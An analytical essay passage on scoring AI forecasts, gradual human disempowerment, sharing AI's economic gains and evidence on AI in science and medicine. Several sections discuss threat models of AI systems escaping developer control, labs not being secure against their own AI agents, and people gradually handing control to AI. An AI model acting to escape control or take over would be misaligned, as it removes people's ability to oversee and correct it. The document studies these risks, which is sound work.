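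The ranking also depends on whether one compares predicted success rates or the predicted effect of AI on them. The virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The combined estimate for a typical task is 1.4, which is closer to the virologists' figure. The virologists greatly overestimated what beginners could do, but they may have better predicted how much AI would help.

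Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

It makes sense that these estimates moved only a little. The question included accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with whether AI helps novices, and models in 2028 will be about three years newer than those in the trial. The estimates also became more alike, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

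### Are tests underestimated and real effects overestimated?

So far, forecasters seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimated the real-world effects that would follow. A plausible reason is that people have to turn a model's knowledge into results. On the virology test, according to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, but the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have used weaker models, but they probably also failed to get many correct answers from the AI or to recognise them. The test also involved none of the physical work that a laboratory would require.

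Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a Google and MIT report which found that researchers use AI a great deal, but that it helps less in the laboratory.

Another set of forecasts doesn't fit the pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's predictions with what happened by the end of 2025.

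| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

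These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They also underestimated revenue, which is a real-world effect, by nearly half. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had slightly overestimated benchmark results and greatly underestimated revenue.

The difference is probably due largely to who answered. Half of the 421 respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were unlikely to underestimate AI's test scores. Revenue is also a very different measure from laboratory success, because a company can earn billions from AI that writes software even if the same AI is little help to someone handling cells.

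The broad pattern is therefore doubtful, but some evidence supports a narrower one, that high scores on written tests have been a poor guide to how much AI helps beginners with physical work. That evidence comes mainly from one trial, and the pattern doesn't apply to hacking, where AI can do the whole job on a computer.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a useful check because it contains many dated predictions that its authors later graded. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timetable was close to the lead author's median forecast when they began writing.

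AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of actual progress with that in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, if a development takes 18 months instead of the scenario's 12, actual progress is at 67% of the scenario's pace. The overall figure for 2025 was about 65%.

This average covers very different results. In the scenario, scores on a software-repair benchmark rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. As with the 421 forecasters, people who expected fast progress were too optimistic about a benchmark but not about revenue.

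The average also depends on how it is calculated. The predictions were first averaged within categories, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. Time horizons were at 66% of the pace in the originally published graph, but that graph contained an error, and they were at 104% of the pace in a central version of the underlying model.

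Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% as a working figure. At that pace, AI would take over coding in mid-2027. Progress in AI coding had sped up, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that it was faster than the group expected. But the group had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that events were moving closer to the scenario's pace.

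The scenario was less accurate about how people and governments would react. Its authors found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the story by mid-2026, and their largest error was expecting much more public concern about AI. They also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. They now doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic meets this standard, because neither seems secure against its own AI agents, though both may protect their model weights better against theft. This security prediction is one of the few about safeguards that anyone has graded, and it was probably too optimistic.

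The claim that AI in late 2025 could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons is harder to grade. Its authors consider it on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their biological risk ratings. But the companies raised them because they could no longer rule out such help, which is weaker evidence than showing that AI actually provides it.

### Why forecasts about safeguards are hard to score

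Most of this record concerns what AI can do, partly because forecasts about safeguards often depend on conditions that are never met exactly. The experts estimated that strong safeguards would keep the epidemic risk at 0.4%, assuming, among other things, that the major economies require DNA screening. If only some of them do, or if their laws leave out machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, it is unclear whether the forecast applies. Even if every condition were met, researchers couldn't check how much difference the safeguards made, because they could not observe the same year without them.

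The AI Futures Project now says its forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible. That condition can also become an excuse for a missed forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work since the summer, so if AI doesn't take over coding until 2028, supporters and critics can disagree about whether to blame the pauses or the forecast.

Some forecasts can't be scored because the measure they rely on is dropped. The 421 forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

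Catastrophes are also so rare that a few quiet years reveal little about whose estimate was right.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that attackers will shut down a large group of hospitals within a year. The hospitals repair their systems in response, and no attack succeeds. On the usual squared-error score, she gets 0.09, while someone who gave a 0% chance gets a perfect 0. She may have been right about the danger, but the outcome would have been the same if she had been wrong.

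She could reduce this problem by giving separate probabilities in advance for hospitals that make the repairs and hospitals that don't. If hundreds of hospitals make the repairs at different times, researchers can compare how often attackers get into hospitals in each group. The comparison would be imperfect, because hospitals that act early are probably better run in other ways, but it would provide much more evidence than waiting for a single disaster.

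### What could be scored soon?

Several existing forecasts will come due within about two years, though almost all of them concern capability.

| Question | Forecast | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | End of 2026 |
| The same horizon at the pace of *AI 2027* | About three working weeks | End of 2026 |
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue in *AI 2027* | $55 billion | End of 2026 |
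| Powerful AI by early 2027, as Anthropic predicted | About 6% likely | Early 2027 |
| First model with an 80% horizon of eight hours | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | From now on |
| Novices with 2026 models who complete the core laboratory tasks | 7% | When someone repeats the trial |

The second forecast looks likely to fail. The time horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to get from about three hours in May to 120 hours by the end of December. The 6% comes from Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which also defines powerful AI precisely enough for people to check the prediction.

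Repeating the laboratory trial with more people would be especially useful. In a group of 77, five successes would be 6.5% and six would be 7.8%, so chance could easily make a forecast of 7% look right or wrong. The researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 7% to 14%, and the forecasters expect a success rate of only 11% even in 2030. The forecasters said that if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the epidemic risk would rise to 0.7%.

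Forecasters could write similar questions about safeguards now. How many months will it take an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network? What share of the serious software flaws reported in January 2027 will developers have fixed by April, and how many users will have installed the fixes? Will the United States, the European Union and China all require DNA suppliers to screen orders by the end of 2028? The last question concerns one of the conditions behind the 2025 survey's most hopeful result.

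## If safeguards hold, will prosperity follow?

Most of these forecasts concern disasters or the capabilities that could lead to them. Even if the safeguards work, so that nobody starts an epidemic with AI's help and no AI system escapes its developer's control, people might not get the cures and growth that Amodei describes. They could gradually lose their influence over companies and governments, a few owners could keep most of the gains, or the gains could take decades to arrive.

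### Losing control without an attack

Institutions look after people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their labour. A company has to pay its employees enough to keep them. A government depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it can't mistreat too many of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that if AI replaces this labour, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others. Companies that no longer need employees can spend their profits on lobbying for weaker labour laws, while people without wages have less money to oppose that lobbying.

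Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence even if there is no single breakthrough in AI and no AI system is hostile. They consider this an existential catastrophe, even though people might live through it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a similar process inside companies in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The essay appears on OpenAI's website but gives his personal views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than people can, even people who use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, competition will push them to step aside. Ball doesn't claim to know what would happen next. The AI systems might treat people generously, a small group might hold extraordinary power, or everyone might be powerless. He objects that many people in the AI industry quietly accept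 the end of human primacy in any of these cases.

This could happen even if some managers refused to step aside. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 3% a year, while the other lets AI make the decisions and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the second company will have almost 80% of their combined sales, so AI will control most of the business even though the first company's managers never gave up control.

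Ball is even more worried about the state. Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (August 2026) argues that political power has always required many people's cooperation, because rulers needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to pay taxes. A government with autonomous weapons, automated offices and tax revenue from data centres might need hardly any of them. It could build machines that would fire on a crowd when ordered, which soldiers have sometimes refused to do.

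Safeguards against misuse and misalignment do little to prevent gradual loss of control, because every AI system involved may be doing exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and caused by many actors. In its example, people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford basic necessities. Preventing this would depend in large part on decisions made outside AI companies about where to use AI and how to meet people's needs.

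Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. This suggests that legal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old too, and who could strike if a government abolished pensions. Nobody knows how long the same rights would last if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection is reasonable, because AI companies need electricity, building permits and public order, and voters who have lost their jobs could elect a government that restricts all three. But voters can interrupt the process only while governments still have to listen to them, and early changes, such as a bank replacing its junior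 analysts, may look too ordinary to provoke much resistance.

AI companies may be among the first places where people hand over much of their work to AI. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI soon do most of the work of developing better AI. People would eventually only read experimental results and review reports. Piper wants the government to regulate these companies.

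### Were people ever in control?

In another essay, *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, Piper thinks a future in which AI makes the world enormously rich and kills nobody could still be disappointing. The political commentator Hanania quotes her as saying that futurists expect the economy to grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold, yet describe a world with little for most people to look forward to. Piper thinks people should aim for a future they would be eager to live in.

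Richard Hanania found the essay annoying and replied that humans were never in control. This is largely true of individuals. A factory worker in 1950 had almost no say over interest rates, wars or which products his employer made, and he probably didn't feel in control of civilisation. But factory workers could stop production together. Ball and Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing that collective influence, which was real even though no individual controlled it.

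*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related doubt about whether civilisation still organises itself around human flourishing. It suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. If so, AI would not be the only cause, but it could still remove what influence people have left.

Some people would hand over control to a good enough AI. According to *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), the writer Scott Alexander has argued that if a superintelligence were godlike in both intelligence and benevolence, people should ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. This is hard to dispute if one accepts the premise, since overruling such a system would presumably make things worse. But nobody knows how to check whether an AI is that benevolent, and people who handed over control by mistake might be unable to take it back.

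Jack Despain Zhou's essay suggests that something would be missing even if the AI were benevolent. A friend of his asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run, and had a new world record within a couple of days. The friend got the record without learning the skills that earlier record holders had. That hardly matters for a cancer drug, since patients want the cure whoever finds it, but it matters much more for activities that people value partly because they are difficult.

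In *AI #196* (November 2026), Mowshowitz asks how people could build superintelligence without handing power over to it. If the only ways to avoid a handover are even worse, he thinks perhaps nobody should build it. Critics accuse Anthropic of planning a handover, but Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan at all. In that case, competition could determine the outcome by default, as in the example of the two companies.

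### Who gets the gains?

People can earn money from their work or from what they own, such as shares, land and data centres. If AI does more of the work, a larger part of the economy's income goes to owners. In *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK*, Pethokoukis (2025) considers the extreme case where AI can do every productive task. The size of the economy would then depend on computing power rather than the number of people. People who owned nothing of value would have to rely on gifts or government payments.

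Wages can fall even in a booming economy. Total wages are

*labour's share of income × total output*

so they fall if the share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. Suppose 100 people all work and produce $5 million a year, of which 60% goes to wages, and ten of them own all the capital. AI then makes output five times as large but cuts labour's share to 10%. The table compares the results with and without a public fund that owns 20% of the capital and pays everyone an equal dividend.

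| Annual income | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $5 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Wage per person | $30,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Dividend per person | None | None | $45,000 |
| Private capital income per owner | $200,000 | $2.25 million | $1.8 million |

Without the fund, 90 of the 100 people are poorer, even though the economy has grown fivefold. With it, their income more than doubles, and the owners' income from capital is still nine times what it was before. If AI creates anything like the wealth that optimists expect, sharing it would be easily affordable, but getting the owners to give up the 20% would be harder.

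OpenAI has proposed a fund of this kind. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents a set of policies meant to share prosperity as AI approaches superintelligence. ITnews' *OpenAI (ChatGPT) заявила про початок ери суперінтелекту* lists the main ones:

- a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a share of the growth from AI
- trials of a 32-hour working week
- benefits that people keep when they change employers
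- lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital and corporate profits
- extra support that starts automatically when AI displaces many workers
- a right of access to AI, as basic infrastructure like electricity

The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, which stands to gain from AI, accepts that AI could enrich a small elite while everyone else faces instability. The firm's *Thought Provoking* suggests a universal basic income and funds like those Norway built from its oil revenue. It argues that annual growth of 5% or more, rather than 2%, would pay for them. After ten years, an economy growing at 5% would be about a third larger than one growing at 2%, so a government could redistribute a great deal and still leave investors better off.

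Norway is an encouraging example, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Governments elsewhere have often used oil money to govern without their citizens' support. AI could give a government a similar source of income, so it probably matters whether people secure their claims to that income before or after they lose their bargaining power.

The criticisms of OpenAI's proposals are largely about power. Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* argues that the proposals would share the gains without dispersing power. A citizen who receives a dividend may still have no say over how the company that funds it uses its AI. Minutes' *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* points out that workers won the forty-hour week and the right to organise through strikes and political pressure, sometimes at the risk of being shot, and not as a favour from companies.

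That history makes Kulveit and colleagues' argument more troubling, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. If workers have to force companies to share the gains from AI, they should do so while they can still halt production. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels blames American politicians for leaving the subject to technology companies. OpenAI's interest in the outcome is a good reason for legislators to write their own proposal, but a public fund could be a good idea no matter who proposes it.

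National funds also leave out foreigners. If American AI replaces call-centre workers in Manila, an American fund would pay citizens in Ohio but not the workers who lost their jobs. The Philippine government could tax the companies that use the AI, but it couldn't easily tax the AI's owners abroad.

### When safeguards concentrate power

Some measures that make AI safer also strengthen the companies that control it. Tiered access lets a developer decide which businesses get its most powerful tools. Keeping model weights closed forces everyone else to rent those tools, and large companies can more easily afford expensive safety tests. Ball told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he worries about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies become worth $50 trillion each, well above the annual output of the American economy.

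In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), software engineer Ian Duncan argues that a handful of companies are using fear of AI to lock everyone else out. He takes some dangers seriously, above all cheap AI-assisted hacking of fragile infrastructure, but he also sees the companies' control over the technology as a danger. Even if he is right about their motives, a particular restriction may still be necessary. For example, a company can profit from keeping a hacking tool to itself and still be right that criminals would misuse it.

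Ball's own remedies have the same problem, because they are meant to keep people in charge but could give control to very few of them. Harvard Salient, a student publication, reports in *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* that he told an audience at Harvard in October that protecting human primacy might require restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The publication objects that this would create a monopoly that would presumably include OpenAI.

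Narrow, temporary restrictions would reduce this conflict. A developer could withhold only the functions that help attackers, publish its criteria for access, and let an outside body hear appeals. The restriction could end once defenders had repaired the systems at risk. For dangerous biological knowledge, building adequate defenses might take many years.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly enough for most of these scenarios. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. Each step has its own delays, so a sudden improvement in models needn't produce a sudden change in society.

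When factories adopted electricity, owners who simply replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around many small motors. A hospital that buys an AI system may face the same problem, since it has to change its records, staffing and legal responsibilities before patients benefit much.

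OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* calls the resulting gap between what AI can do and how institutions use it "capability overhang" and warns that waiting for certainty may give competitors more time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about the delay, partly because it also gives people time to discover problems. They expect many future jobs to consist of supervising AI.

Criminals don't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before they use a new model, so slow adoption could hold back the benefits of AI more than its misuse.

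Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to address misuse through *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them, rather than by restricting who can have powerful AI. Like Toner, they think restrictions become hard to enforce as models get cheaper. They also object that restrictions concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of the few protected models leaks or fails. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes a similar argument about fire from the physicist Michael Nielsen. People use fire codes, inspections and suitable materials to make the surroundings safe, rather than trying to make matches safe.

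The comparison is persuasive for defences like clean air and hospitals that can run without computers. But cities often improved their fire codes after terrible fires, which was possible because people survived to rebuild. An engineered pandemic might not allow that kind of learning. Restricting the most dangerous capabilities for a while and building resilience in the meantime seems better than doing only one, especially in biology.

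Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with people who expect faster change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they explained that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. Two months later, they and members of the AI Futures Project published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI able to do practically everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems. The main remaining question is when, if ever, such AI will arrive.

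### What the economic evidence shows

By late 2025, companies had adopted AI faster than they had profited from it. The consulting firm McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2025* that most organisations it surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 39% saw any effect on operating profit.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the profit figure is a crude measure. It counts a company the same whether AI raised its profit by 0.1% or by 10%, so it is a poor guide to the average gain. Competition can also lead companies to pass the benefits to customers as lower prices, which would leave profits unchanged.

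A large gain on one task can also shrink before it reaches customers, because the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the total, as they do in drug development. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work needed to release a program, and planning, testing and other tasks take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the number of releases rises by

*1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) − 1 ≈ 30%*

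Even if AI made coding instant, software output would rise by only 56%. AI that could also plan and test would remove this limit, but the additional programs would make people better off only if someone wanted to use them.

AI already appears to be hurting some young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Companies may have hired fewer beginners, so the figure doesn't mean that 13% of these workers lost their jobs. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew.

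The cause is still disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes would have hurt young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company and still found the decline for young people in exposed jobs. That makes a general hiring freeze a less likely explanation, but companies may still have saved money by cutting junior programmers first. AI is probably part of the cause, though 13% may overstate its effect.

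If companies stop training beginners, they may later have too few experienced people to supervise AI. Each company can hope that others will train beginners, so the shortage could happen even though every company wants to avoid it.

### Benefits in science and medicine

Scientific discoveries are a better test of Amodei's optimism than company profits, because he expects the largest gains to come from science. Mathematical discoveries are the easiest to check. Mowshowitz reported in November that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis. A claim this large also needs independent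 review. Even if the proof is correct, it won't directly improve anyone's health or income.

The evidence for AI in breast cancer screening is much closer to everyday life. The MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in early 2026, randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening in which AI helped read the images. About 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI-assisted group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that AI-assisted screening was not substantially worse. Using AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

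The trial is strong evidence of a modest benefit, but it didn't show that fewer women died. The system is also a specialised tool, not the general AI that Amodei has in mind. The saved time helps patients only if hospitals buy the system and use the extra hours to see more patients.
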